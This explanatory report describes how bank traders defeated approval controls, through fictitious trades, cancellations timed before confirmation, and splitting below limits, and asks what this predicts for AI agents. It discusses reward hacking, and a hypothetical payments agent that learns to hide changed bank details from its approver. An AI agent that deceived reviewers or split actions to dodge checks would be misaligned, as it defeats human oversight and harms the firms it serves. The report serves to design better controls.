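# How insiders defeat approval controls in banks, and what that predicts for AI agents

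## How approval controls work and why an AI agent might seek approval

An approval control is a rule that an action takes effect only after someone other than the requester has checked and accepted it. The requester wants the action, and the reviewer approves or checks it. Either may be a person or an AI system. Banks use approval controls wherever an employee could commit the bank's money. They reinforce these controls with separation of duties, dividing a transaction so that no one person can request, approve, record and reconcile it. According to the Association of Corporate Treasurers, a professional body for people who manage companies' cash and financial risk, the aim is that no employee should be able both to commit a fraud or an error and to conceal it. A dishonest employee then needs accomplices to commit a fraud and hide it.

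Separation of duties was already a familiar principle in March 1995, two weeks after the collapse of Barings, a London merchant bank. In a written answer recorded in Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament, a Treasury minister listed the functions that the Bank of England expected banks to keep apart, namely authorisation, execution, valuation, reconciliation, custody and recording. Barings had let one man run both the trading and the paperwork in Singapore. Three other banks did divide duties, at least on paper, but traders there later got past the controls. Investigators described how they did it, in places entry by entry.

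Companies now put AI agents in a position much like a trader's. An agent drafts a payment or a software change, and a person or a second program accepts or rejects it. The bank cases show how a requester can get approval for something the reviewer should reject. An AI agent may be able to use some of the same methods even if nobody has taught it to cheat.

### One trade from order to settlement

When a trader at a New York bank buys €10 million from another bank at $1.10 per euro, for delivery in two days, three groups of staff handle the trade. The front office makes the trade, the middle office monitors risk and results, and the back office confirms, settles and books the trade. Banks split the work differently, and some call the middle and back offices together "operations". The Foreign Exchange Committee's *Management of Operational Risk in Foreign Exchange* (2004), a guide from an industry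 group sponsored by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, divides the trade's path through the bank into seven steps.

Most approval happens in the first step, before anyone trades. The bank establishes who the other party (the counterparty) is, signs the legal agreements and sets a credit line, which is the most it is willing to have at stake with that counterparty. Managers also set the trader's limits, the amounts above which an action needs further approval or is forbidden. Within those limits, the trader can act without asking anyone. The purchase binds the bank as soon as the two traders agree on it, so the later steps cannot prevent the deal. They determine whether the bank accepts the trader's account of the deal and whether it pays.

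The trader or an assistant then enters the trade's counterparty, amount, price and delivery date in the bank's systems. Electronic platforms can enter trades automatically, but otherwise the bank's first record of the trade is whatever that person typed. That one entry updates the trader's position, the profit figure, the credit line and the general ledger, which is the bank's main set of accounts. If the entry is wrong or late, all of these are wrong too. The Foreign Exchange Committee wants trades entered immediately, and it wants both traders and operations staff involved in any later correction or cancellation.

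Next, the back office confirms the trade by asking the other bank directly whether it exists on the stated terms. The guide says this should happen within two hours where possible, and by the end of the day at the latest. The message should go from the back office's own system to the counterparty without passing through any other department. This is the first time the trader's entry is checked against information from outside the bank. The check catches honest mistakes, such as a price with two digits swapped. It also catches a fictitious trade, an entry in the bank's systems for a trade that no outside party agreed to, because nobody at the other bank will recognise it. According to the Foreign Exchange Committee, a broker's note cannot replace an answer from the counterparty, trades between two desks of the same bank need confirming too, and the back office must never hand control of an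 unconfirmed trade to the traders.

If the two banks have done 25 trades in the same pair of currencies that settle on the same day, they may combine them into one or two payments, which is called netting. The back office should still confirm each of the 25 trades separately, because a trade wrongly added or left out is hard to spot in the total.

The trade settles on the delivery date, when $11 million goes out and €10 million comes in through accounts the bank holds with other banks in each currency. Traders are not allowed to issue or authorise these payments. Afterwards the back office carries out a reconciliation, which is a comparison of two records of the same transactions. Here it compares the cash it expected with the cash shown on the account statements. An item that does not match is called a break. Money may have failed to arrive, arrived in the wrong amount, or arrived unexpectedly.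 A fictitious trade that is still on the books on its delivery date produces a break because no one on the other side pays. Most breaks have ordinary causes, so someone has to judge which ones point to something more serious.

In the last step, accountants who do not trade value the position every day, using prices from independent sources. They compare the profit in the traders' system with the profit in the operations system, and look for trades at prices that did not exist in the market that day. These checks should catch a trader who reports a gain that was not possible at market prices.

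Every check after the trader's entry compares that entry with another record. The comparison can expose a false entry only if the other record comes from a source the trader cannot tamper with, and only if it happens before the trader can change the entry. But confirmation takes hours, settlement takes days or months depending on the contract, and banks run some accounting checks only at the end of the month. The operations staff must also be independent of the traders. The Foreign Exchange Committee wants them to report to their own managers and wants banks to set their pay separately from the traders'.

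### Limits, positions and value at risk

A limit works only if something happens when a trader exceeds it. *Unauthorised trading frameworks* (2025), a consultation draft from the industry-funded Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block prevents the action, though in some cases a more senior person can release it. A soft block is typically a warning message that the trader acknowledges before continuing, and the FMSB does not count it as a control. In this report's terms, a soft block leaves the requester as the only reviewer. The FMSB issued its final text on 9 October 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FMSB Statement of Good Practice on Unauthorised Trading Frameworks* (2025).

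Banks do not always enforce even clear limits. In 2012 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the British financial regulator, fined the Swiss bank UBS. The FSA's *Final Notice* on the case describes a London trading desk with a limit of $100 million during the day and $50 million overnight. The desk broke its limits four times in just over three weeks of 2011, and on two of those occasions no manager took any specific action.

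The UBS limits applied to the desk's net position, which is what remains after subtracting opposite trades from each other. The gross position is the total size of all trades. Suppose a trader buys €100 million of share-index futures (contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date) and sells €98 million of the same futures. The net position is €2 million and the gross position is €198 million. If the market falls by a tenth, the trader loses €10 million on the futures bought and gains €9.8 million on those sold, for a net loss of €200,000. Banks set limits on the net position because it is a fair guide to the danger.

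If the €98 million sale is fictitious, the reported net position is still €2 million, but a 10% fall in price costs the bank the full €10 million. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the French bank's internal inspection report on its trader Jérôme Kerviel, describes a much larger case. Kerviel's desk had a net limit of €125 million, but in January 2008 he held a position of €49 billion, nearly 400 times as much. His manager properly compared the desk's reported net position with the limit, but fictitious opposite trades had hidden the real one. A fictitious trade that shrinks the net position enlarges the gross one, so a check on gross size may catch what a check on net size misses. At the time, the bank's operations division had no control aimed at positions of high nominal value.

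Value at risk, a further step away from the raw trades, is an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in a hundred. Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002) describes the version used at Allfirst, a bank in Baltimore. A computer generated 1,000 hypothetical sets of exchange rates and volatilities, calculated the portfolio's profit or loss under each, and took the tenth-worst result, so about 99% of the simulated outcomes were better. Allfirst's currency trader, John Rusnak, had a limit of $1.55 million on this measure, and the bank's systems rarely showed him above it.

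The calculation doesn't show how bad the remaining one case in a hundred might be. For approval, a more important weakness is that the simulation starts from the positions in the bank's records. If those records include a fictitious hedge, an invented trade that appears to offset a real one, the simulation will correctly compute the risk of a portfolio that the bank does not own.

### The four main cases

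| Case | Loss | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Barings, 1995 | £827 million | Nick Leeson made unauthorised bets on Japanese markets, hid the losses in secret accounts and ran the back office that processed his trades |
| Allfirst, 2002 | $691 million | John Rusnak covered currency losses with fictitious options that the back office did not confirm |
| Société Générale, 2008 | €4.9 billion | Jérôme Kerviel masked very large bets with fictitious opposite trades and cancelled them before anyone checked |
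| UBS, 2011 | $2.3 billion | Kweku Adoboli offset real positions with fictitious trades and entered some genuine trades late |

The Barings figure is the one the Chancellor of the Exchequer gave Parliament in July 1995 (Hansard, 1995). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) gives a total of £927 million, which includes the cost of closing all the positions. Kerviel's €4.9 billion is a loss of €6.4 billion in January 2008, net of €1.5 billion in concealed profit from the year before.

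The investigators had better evidence about what the traders did than about why. Leeson declined to cooperate with the official inquiry into Barings. Rusnak refused to speak to Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, who had 30 days to investigate and could not compel witnesses. Société Générale's inspectors could not question the assistant they suspected of helping Kerviel. A court convicted Adoboli on two counts of fraud and acquitted him on four of false accounting. This gap in the evidence is acceptable for a comparison with AI, since an agent could do what a trader did without sharing the trader's reasons.

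Société Générale's inspectors found no indication that Kerviel embezzled anything, but they did find that his concealed trades raised his official earnings and therefore the bonus he could hope for. Rusnak's contract gave him 30 percent of any net trading profit above five times his salary, and he was due to receive $220,456 four days after Allfirst discovered the fraud. Both men stood to gain from the profit recorded in their bank's books, whether or not it was real.

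### Agents, reward and approval

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Engineers connect the model to tools such as a browser, a database or a payments system. The agent reads its task, picks an action, reads the result and picks the next action. In an accounts department, it might read an invoice, look up the supplier, draft the payment and send it to a manager for release.

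Developers train such systems partly through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, and a person or a program scores each attempt. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that whatever the agent did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. Nobody specifies the right steps, and the procedure cannot account for anything the designers wanted that the score does not reflect.

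Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the measure used to train or judge an AI system without doing what the measure was meant to capture. In a standard example from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, using the game's points as the reward. The boat learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It outscored human players but never finished the race. The program had no concept of a race and circled because that earned more points.

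Human approval can replace points as the reward. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons of short video clips to train simulated robots. One robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to earn approval by placing its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people watching.

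Approval can also matter when an agent is not being trained, because the agent may need it to finish a task. The payments agent is told to get the invoice paid, and the system will not pay until the manager accepts. When the manager refuses, the agent reads the reason, revises the request and tries again, as its owners want. By persisting, it will also find a revision that satisfies the manager without fixing the problem, if one exists. An approval-seeking agent is an AI agent whose training or task selects for a reviewer's acceptance.

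Training can teach an agent to withhold information from its approver without any malice or intent to deceive on the agent's part. Suppose the payments agent attaches a short note to each request, and the notes vary a little between attempts. Some mention that the supplier changed its bank details last week, which is a classic warning sign of fraud. Managers tend to query those requests, which lowers the score for the attempt, while requests whose notes leave out the change go through. Training reinforces what went through, so after enough rounds the agent stops mentioning changed bank details, and the manager sees less than before. A capable agent might also intend to hide the change, but the outcome does not depend on that.

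The usual way to win approval is to do good work, which is why training on approval produces useful systems at all. Developers also train models to be honest, which works against the drift in the example. The problem arises only where what the reviewer checks differs from what the reviewer cares about. How often that happens depends at least as much on the reviewer as on the agent, and the bank inquiries are mostly studies of reviewers.

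### Three questions to ask of each strategy

Whether the agent can use the strategy depends on what its tools let it do, regardless of its instructions. Kerviel posted adjustments to the valuation of his own trades, a job that normally belonged to trading assistants. Société Générale's rules did not give him this role, but its computers did not stop him. An agent that can submit a request but cannot edit, cancel or re-date it afterwards can use far fewer of the traders' methods.

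Many irregular moves do nothing to raise the chance of approval, and others only postpone a refusal. Whether a move helps often depends on timing. Kerviel's adjustments helped him because the bank checked them only at the end of the month. If an agent's score is set when its work is accepted, and nothing discovered later can lower it, a trick that would fail within a month still earns the full score.

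An agent could find a way around a control by trial and error or learn it from text. Trial and error works best when one small change already improves the odds of approval, as with the missing line about bank details, because training can reinforce that change. It works badly for a scheme whose parts are useless until they are all in place. Rusnak's scheme, for example, needed pairs of fictitious options with equal premiums and different expiry dates, and a back office that would not confirm them. An agent would be unlikely to stumble on that combination, but a language model may not need to. The account by Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz of how the pairs worked is on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website, where anyone can collect it as training text.

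## Splitting a large action into small ones

A requester who knows the approval limit can avoid review by splitting a large request into smaller ones. Suppose a company lets its staff pay bills of up to 10,000 without approval and requires a manager to approve anything larger. An employee who wants to send 95,000 to one account can make ten payments of 9,500 without asking the manager. Each payment complies with the rule. The employee doesn't have to forge a document or lie, and a manager who happened to check one of the payments would find nothing wrong with it.

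The obvious fix is a rolling cap, which limits the total sent in any seven days. With a cap of 20,000, the employee can make two payments of 9,500 in a week but not a third, so sending the 95,000 takes five weeks. That gives other people more time to notice. But the cap only slows the transfers, and would still allow up to 1.04 million over a year.

Moving an amount A takes at least A/L payments, rounded up, under a per-payment limit of L, and at least A/C weeks under a weekly cap of C. Lowering the limit makes splitting more tedious for a person who types each request, but it makes little difference to a program, which can submit a hundred requests as easily as ten. Splitting is also easy to find by trial and error, because an AI agent whose request for 95,000 has failed only needs to lower the amount to get some of the money through.

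### Deposits, purchases and loans

Banks in the United States must report any cash transaction over $10,000 to the government, according to a law firm's guide, Federal Criminal Defense Advocates' *31 U.S. Code § 5324*. Someone who wants to keep $50,000 in cash private might therefore deposit it in batches of less than $10,000. Lawyers call this structuring, and it has been a federal offence since 1987. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 USC 5324) forbids causing or trying to cause a bank to miss a report "for the purpose of evading" the requirement.

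Each deposit is legal on its own, and the money may come from an honest business, so the offence depends on purpose. Prosecutors at first also had to show that the defendant acted wilfully, but Congress dropped that requirement in 1994. Prosecutors now have to prove only the purpose of evading the report, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to ten if the defendant was also breaking another law, or if the offence was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 within 12 months, according to FindLaw's text of the section. The $100,000 test applies to the total, so making each deposit smaller does not avoid it.

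A rule that bans splitting payments only when the intent is to avoid approval would work badly for an AI agent that has merely learned that smaller requests go through. A company would do better to ban the pattern of payments regardless of the intent.

Splitting has a longer record with purchase cards. US government employees use these much like company credit cards, for small purchases that skip the normal buying procedures. Jackson Kelly's *Short Take*, a law firm's summary of one audit, cites the federal rule against dividing a purchase to stay under a card's limit. Cardholders do it anyway. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress, and its 2002 report on the Army, *Purchase Cards*, describes cardholders who made many similar purchases to get round a $2,500 limit.

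Inspectors at a Veterans Affairs hospital examined 130 purchases and found that 37 were splits, according to the newsletter FEDweek. Cardholders avoided a $3,000 limit on supplies in 23 of them and a $2,500 limit on services in the other 14. One cardholder bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900 and made a second purchase 22 minutes later. The inspectors blamed approving officials who had not monitored the cardholders properly. For the hospital as a whole, the inspectors projected a much lower rate of improper purchases, about 100 out of 5,100 in the period, worth $240,000.

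Estimates of how common splitting is depend heavily on how auditors look for it. USDA OIG (2024), the Agriculture Department's inspector general, sampled 200 of 428,645 card transactions and found four that were part of a split. If the sample was random, the true share is plausibly between about 0.5% and 5%. FEDweek reported that a computer search across the Department of Veterans Affairs flagged some 226,000 potential split purchases involving more than $560 million. The search matched details such as date, seller and card number, which doesn't prove that the purchases were split.

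By contrast, GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) found little evidence of improper or potentially fraudulent small purchases across the government, although many records were incomplete. Sampling single purchases is a poor way to find splits, because each piece looks proper on its own. But GAO's auditors also ran targeted searches of the data, so their result deserves some weight.

A loan officer can approve loans only up to a set amount, and the law caps what a bank may lend to one borrower. Both limits depend on who counts as one borrower. The inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at American banks, reviews costly bank failures. Its *Material Loss Review of the Failure of the Connecticut Bank of Commerce* (2003) describes a bank chairman who borrowed in other people's names.

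The chairman of the Connecticut bank wanted it to buy MTB Bank, which had almost three times as much in assets, and promised to put in $20 million of new capital to pay for it. In March 2000 his bank lent about $20 million to companies that he, his family and his associates controlled. The money passed to the chairman, who bought $10 million of the bank's common stock, while a company he controlled bought $10 million of preferred stock. The bank then bought MTB with this capital, which was in effect the money it had lent out.

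Bankers call these nominee loans: loans in one party's name for another's use. According to the FDIC's charges, the bank's directors approved most of them. They would have found a single $20 million loan to the chairman much harder to approve. The FDIC treats lending to individuals as a possible sign of poor diversification once it reaches 25% of a bank's core capital, and in October 1997 this bank had about $8 million in core capital and reserves. This case is a weaker example of splitting than the purchase cards, because the scheme relied more on hiding the borrower than on keeping each loan small. Examiners noticed the burst of lending a year later and traced the money. The bank closed in June 2002, costing the insurance fund an estimated $63 million.

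### Looking for a pile just below the limit

Auditors usually find splits by matching records from the same buyer and seller. Economists can detect a limit's effect without identifying individual cases. If the limit doesn't influence anyone, contracts worth slightly less than the limit should be about as common as contracts worth slightly more. When officials keep contracts under the limit, an excess of contracts appears just below it. Economists call this bunching, and they use the size of the excess to estimate how many contracts officials moved below the limit.

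Palguta and Pertold (2017) studied a Czech reform of July 2006 that let public bodies avoid open auctions for contracts below certain values. For construction the limit was 20 million crowns, or about $1 million. Below it, officials could invite only firms they chose, as long as they invited at least five. The limit applied to the public body's own estimate of the contract's value, made before any firm had bid. Palguta (2016), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, sets out the method in full. The data cover more than 45,000 procurement projects between 2005 and 2010, worth about $52 billion.

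Palguta and Pertold sorted the construction projects into slices 250,000 crowns wide and counted the projects in each. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the three slices just below the limit, and used it to predict how many projects those slices would otherwise have held. The three slices held 581 more projects than predicted, which is more than nine times what the curve predicted for an average slice. The excess was 282 for goods and 501 for services. Together these make up about 11% of everything public bodies bought through the new procedure.

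A smooth curve may be the wrong benchmark, because officials like round numbers such as 20 million. Even before the reform, projects clustered at roughly every million crowns. Palguta and Pertold therefore also compared each slice with the same slice before the reform. By this measure, the number of projects in the last slice below the limit rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. They prefer these estimates, which are lower than those from the curve.

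They also checked whether public bodies happened to need a lot of buildings of about that size. If so, the cluster of contracts should have moved up as construction prices rose between 2007 and 2010, but it stayed at 20 million crowns.

This is strong evidence that the limit led officials to bring projects in below it, but it is weak evidence about any single project. A rise of 156% means that about 100 of every 256 construction projects in the last slice would have been there anyway, and we can't tell from the count which ones. We also can't tell how the others got there, because an official can get under the limit by splitting a project in two or by estimating its cost low, and both raise the count just below the limit.

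Motives are just as hard to infer. Some officials may have wanted to save time or to keep out firms with a poor record. More worryingly, Palguta and Pertold found that after the reform, construction projects just below the limit were about three times as likely as before to go to firms whose owners could stay anonymous. Measured against the official estimate, those firms' prices were also about 9 percentage points higher than other firms'. But the data did not include the quality of the work, so the study could not establish whether the public lost overall.

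In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found bunching in Italian public works where appointed officials led the administration, but not where elected officials did.

A requester who knows about the test can avoid it. Fifteen payments of varying size, all between 4,000 and 9,000, would move the 95,000 without creating a pile at any amount. The test also needs a lot of data, so it would not detect ten payments by one employee. It may suit AI agents better, since an agent can make thousands of requests in a month. The company that runs the agent can also repeat the Czech comparison on purpose, by changing the limit for a few weeks and checking whether the pile moves with it.

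### Spreading the warnings

Warning signs can be divided up, just as money can. Jérôme Kerviel removed his false trades before anyone checked them, but they still set off alerts. After the fraud, Société Générale's inspectors searched the bank's e-mails and found 74 alerts about his trades between June 2006 and January 2008. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and another 25 indirectly. The alerts came from 11 kinds of control, and each team dealt with its own discrepancy. One team queried trades with no named counterparty. Another found that the bank's figures for his trades differed from a subsidiary's by hundreds of millions of euros, and accountants saw balances jump by as much as €54 billion.

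The inspectors concluded that Kerviel had varied his false trades enough that he faced the same control staff less often. An employee who hears one odd explanation may put it down to a booking error, but has reason to suspect more after hearing five. Even so, one middle-office employee raised seven of the 74 alerts, and the market-risk team raised 25. Varying the trades can therefore explain only part of the failure, because some staff saw several warnings and still let the matter drop.

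The bank's deposits with its broker could also have exposed the size of Kerviel's positions. A bank must put down a deposit for each futures contract it buys, so a large position requires large deposits. From April 2007, Kerviel's trading accounted for about a quarter of the net deposits his division owed its broker in Frankfurt, and for up to 60% in early November. The broker's daily statement broke the deposits down by account, but the team that received it was responsible only for covering the total. The team never analysed the breakdown and didn't know that one of the accounts served only Kerviel's main trading book. A monthly breakdown of the financing costs went to only one manager, five levels above Kerviel.

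### Setting limits on totals

The specific remedy for splitting is to limit totals as well as single actions. A total works only if it includes the pieces of the same large action, and each way of grouping actions misses some splits. A total for each person catches one employee who makes ten payments, but misses colleagues who divide the payments among themselves. FEDweek reported that the Interior Department's inspector general found cardholders who appeared to be splitting purchases with others in their units.

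Adding up transactions by counterparty catches those colleagues if they all buy from the same seller, but it misses a borrower who uses several companies, as the Connecticut chairman did. To catch that, the bank has to add up transactions by purpose, which means following the money to its final use. All $20 million of the Connecticut loans went into the bank's own shares, so a total by purpose would have shown the full amount.

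Purpose is the hardest of these to record, because the reviewer usually learns it from the requester. An employee or an AI agent can keep the pieces of one purchase from being added together by labeling them as ten different projects. The total should also cover every way money can leave. BankBeat, drawing on an FDIC inspector general's review, reported that Citizens Bank in Iowa, which failed in November 2023, advanced extra money to struggling trucking companies by letting them overdraw their accounts, often beyond the state's lending limit. A limit that counted only formal loans would have missed those advances.

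Caps on total payments work better when they cover several periods at once. If the company in the example adds a cap of 40,000 a quarter to its weekly cap of 20,000, paying out the 95,000 takes until the third quarter. When a request breaks a cap, the reviewer should see the whole series of payments, because the last one may be small and look harmless. If the requester is an AI agent, all the copies of it that work for the company should share the same caps, because fifty copies with separate caps could together request fifty times as much.

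A bank can add up warnings in the same way, by keeping one list per trader of the alerts from all its control teams. Whether Kerviel's 74 alerts would have stood out depends on how many alerts honest traders on his desk triggered.

Any rule that totals requests also flags honest ones. If 2% of purchases are pieces of a split, as in the Agriculture Department's sample, and a matching rule flags 90% of those pieces and 5% of honest purchases, then out of 10,000 purchases it flags 180 pieces of splits and 490 honest purchases. Nearly three in four flags would be false alarms. Someone has to read every flag, and at ten minutes each, the 226,000 flags at the Department of Veterans Affairs would occupy about 20 people for a year.

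Honest requesters also have to wait. A supplier that delivers goods worth 6,000 four times a week would exceed the 20,000 cap every week without splitting anything, and the company would hold the supplier's bills until a manager had looked at them. The company can set a higher cap for suppliers it knows, but then a dishonest requester has a reason to send the money through one of them.

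## False entries removed before anyone checks them

Many checks examine records only at one moment, so a requester who knows when a check will happen can make the records look correct just beforehand. Jérôme Kerviel relied on this at Société Générale for two and a half years. He cancelled his fictitious trades before the bank tried to confirm or settle them, and entered new ones if he still had something to hide.

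Kerviel traded turbo warrants, which are options that lapse if the price of a share or an index crosses a set level. The bank sold them to clients and bought the underlying shares or futures to offset its risk, so his desk was not supposed to make large bets on whether markets would rise or fall. Société Générale's inspectors traced his first significant bet of that kind to July 2005, when he held about €10 million of shares in the insurer Allianz. By the end of March 2007 he had sold about €5.5 billion of DAX futures, a bet that the main German share index would fall, and in July the position passed €30 billion.

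### Hiding the positions and the profits

Kerviel had to hide the profits from his bets as well as the bets themselves. By the end of 2007 he had made nearly €1.5 billion, more than a warrants trader could have explained, so he declared €43 million for the year.

While a bet was open, one fictitious trade in the opposite direction could hide both the bet and any gain on it, because a gain on the real futures matched a loss on the invented ones. The inspectors counted 947 fictitious trades of this type and said they might have missed some.

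Once he closed a bet, its profit became final and he needed a false loss to set against it. On 1 March 2007 he recorded a fake purchase of 2,266,500 shares in SolarWorld, a German solar company, at €63 each, and a fake sale of the same number at €53. The two trades left his holding unchanged but produced a false loss of €10 a share, or €22.7 million. The inspectors counted 115 transactions of this type.

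His third method was to post false valuation adjustments, although posting adjustments was his assistants' job. These adjustments were meant to correct errors in the bank's pricing models, and genuine ones rarely exceeded €1 million. The inspectors found nine false ones posted between July 2007 and January 2008, which reduced his profit by amounts ranging from €63 million to €1.49 billion. Four of the nine lasted a single day.

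The results of his main DAX portfolio in early 2007 show how closely he could match the false figures to the real ones.

| Month in 2007 | Result without fictitious trades | Effect of fictitious trades | Result the bank saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | −€15.7 million | +€16.3 million | €0.6 million |
| February | +€45.0 million | −€44.0 million | €1.0 million |
| March | −€27.8 million | +€29.3 million | €1.4 million |

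A manager who read only the last column would have seen a small business growing steadily. Over the three months the fictitious trades added only €1.6 million, so they mainly moved profit from one month to another. Still, that was about half of the portfolio's reported profit for the quarter. Kerviel's bonus depended on such figures. According to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), he received €60,000 for 2006, and for 2007 he asked for €600,000 and obtained €300,000.

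### Why he had time to cancel

Kerviel chose kinds of false trade that the bank did not confirm, or did not confirm for several weeks, because confirmation would have exposed them at once.

By the Société Générale inspectors' count, 743 of the 947 trades had a placeholder instead of a real counterparty. The front-office system accepted placeholders such as "pending", which staff used when a new client was not yet in the database, and it filled in "null" if a trader left the field blank. Of the 743, 358 were "null", a few of which may have been honest mistakes. Trades with a placeholder counted towards the bank's measure of risk, because that measure drew on the front-office system. They did not reach the back office or the accounts, so nobody there tried to confirm them. Kerviel cancelled such trades either before the middle office asked him why the two systems disagreed or when it did.

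Another 202 trades were with the bank's own group, nearly all with ClickOptions, a wholly owned subsidiary. The bank did not confirm internal trades, and it compared its positions with the subsidiary's only once a month. The remaining two named an outside bank.

Kerviel also gave many of his fictitious trades a deferred start date, so that no shares or money would change hands for a month or so. Banks usually confirmed such trades only a few days before the start date. If a trade was due to start in 30 days and the bank confirmed it five days ahead, he had 25 days to cancel it and enter another.

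In a few cases he named a small outside firm that had no agreement with the bank to exchange cash as the value of a trade moved. Larger counterparties have such agreements, and a missing payment would have given him away. That choice eventually exposed him, because the lack of an agreement made the trades look very risky in the bank's capital calculations.

All these arrangements had ordinary uses. Traders sometimes agree a deal before the client is in the database, and a bank has less reason to fear that its own subsidiary will deny a trade. The mistake was to let a trade reduce reported risk before anyone had confirmed it was real.

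### €49 billion under a limit of €125 million

In January 2008, Kerviel held a €49 billion position in futures, this time betting that shares would rise. If he had entered fictitious sales of €48.95 billion, the bank's systems would have reported a net position of €50 million, well within his desk's limit of €125 million. A 1% fall in the market would then have cost the bank €490 million, while its systems would have shown a loss of €0.5 million.

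The gross position in this example is €97.95 billion. If each trade has a size *x*, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, the two measures are:

- net position = |*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ|
- gross position = |*x*₁| + |*x*₂| + … + |*x*ₙ|

No new entry can make the gross position smaller, so every fictitious trade Kerviel added to hide his bets would have pushed him further over a gross limit.

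To set such a limit, the bank would have needed to know how large an honest trader's gross position could get. Kerviel's authorised trading for the bank's own account consisted of buying competitors' turbo warrants and hedging them with futures. According to Société Générale, the whole desk's hedges for this activity came to €916 million over the second half of 2007. The figure leaves out his trading for clients, so a fair limit would have been higher. But his real DAX futures alone would have breached even a €5 billion gross limit by the end of March 2007, almost ten months before the bank discovered him.

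Before the loss, the bank had revised its trading handbook to make managers responsible for checking both net and gross positions daily, but nobody had circulated the new version, dated January 2008. In its newsletter *Unauthorised trading* (2011), the Swiss financial regulator FINMA asked banks to limit both, even where only the net position matters economically.

Gross limits are awkward for businesses that make small profits on very large offsetting trades, as parts of Kerviel's division did. A limit high enough to allow those trades also lets a trader hide unauthorized ones among them. The bank would do better to set a gross limit for each trader, based on that trader's job.

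### Did his managers know?

Société Générale's inspectors suspected a trading assistant of helping Kerviel, but they concluded that Kerviel's superiors did not know how large his positions were or how he hid them. Kerviel has maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing and tolerated it as long as he made money.

Some of the bank's own evidence supports him. His manager had exchanged e-mails with him since November 2004 about bets he opened and closed within a day, which were not part of his job. In July 2005 the manager reprimanded him for holding the Allianz shares overnight, but took no formal action. His profits should also have raised questions. In 2007 he declared €25 million from trading for the bank's own account, but the inspectors could attribute only about €3 million of it to trading he was authorised to do.

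Kerviel would have had little reason to make more than a thousand false entries and forge seven e-mails if everyone who mattered already knew what he was doing. But he might still have needed the entries to deceive the risk and accounting departments while his own managers looked away, so they do not settle whether his managers knew. From the evidence, it seems most likely to me that his managers knew he was breaking the rules but did not know he had €49 billion at stake. However, the inspectors worked for the bank and could not interview the manager who had supervised him until January 2007. PricewaterhouseCoopers, an outside accounting firm, reviewed their work for the board.

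In 2010 a Paris court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data in a computer system, and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2014 but overturned the order to repay, because the lower courts had not taken the bank's faults into account. In 2016 an appeal court in Versailles reduced the damages to €1 million. The bank lost nearly all of its claim because its controls were weak, but that does not show that his managers knew what he was doing.

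Which remedy would have worked depends on whether his managers knew. An earlier confirmation or a gross limit would have alerted them if they did not. If they did, the bank needed to send the same information to someone who did not benefit from his profits.

### Similar methods at UBS

Kweku Adoboli's methods at UBS in 2011 overlapped with Kerviel's. According to the FSA, the front-office system let him record a futures trade with the counterparty entered only as "internal". It did not require him to specify which part of the bank was on the other side, and it did not create a matching entry there. A matching entry would have changed another desk's position by the same amount, and a trader on that desk would probably have complained. Adoboli also invented trades in exchange-traded funds, which are funds whose shares trade like a company's, and gave some of these trades deferred settlement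 dates.

He could also hide real trades by entering them late. His futures trades appeared in the settlement system, but he delayed entering them in the system that measured risk and profit, which let him influence when a gain or loss appeared. A gross limit does not catch this, because a missing trade adds nothing to the total. The bank has to compare its risk system with the settlement system or the exchange's records. UBS staff found late trades this way in August 2011.

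UBS reviewed its controls in 2008 in response to Kerviel's losses and concluded that its reports on cancelled and amended trades were a poor guide to abnormal trading. A second review in December 2010 judged that a new computer system had improved matters. But in 2011 that system sent the report on Adoboli's fund trades to a supervisor who was no longer responsible for the desk. The report on futures did not work until 26 August, less than three weeks before the bank discovered Adoboli's losses. After that date the system sent it only to the desk's traders, whose own trades it covered.

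### Macquarie and the clearing date that never came

In November 2024 the FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), fined the London branch of the Australian bank Macquarie £13,031,400. A trader there had recorded 426 fictitious trades over 20 months, and the bank lost about $57.8 million closing the positions these trades had concealed. The case is useful because the FCA describes how the trader changed his method when the first version attracted attention, though the sums are far smaller than at Société Générale.

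Travis Klein traded freight, iron ore, steel and coal contracts. In June 2020, as his losses grew, his managers told him to reduce the risk in his freight portfolio. He accepted that he could have done it within weeks, but he did not think he could do it in days, and he told the FCA that he felt unable to disappoint his supervisors. He entered fictitious trades that made the risk appear lower, then kept entering them to hide his losses.

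At first, Klein left each false trade in the system for several days and then cancelled it. Every evening the operations staff compared the bank's futures trades with exchange data, so his trades showed up as mismatches, or "breaks", and the staff asked him about them. The comparison left out trades with future clearing dates. On 16 June 2020, an operations employee had told Klein in a chat that a future date would avoid a break when a trade was going to reach the exchange later. From late July, he gave his false trades clearing dates a day or more ahead and kept moving the dates forward, so the trades were never due for checking and could stay in the records for as long as he liked. He used this method for 420 of the 426 trades.

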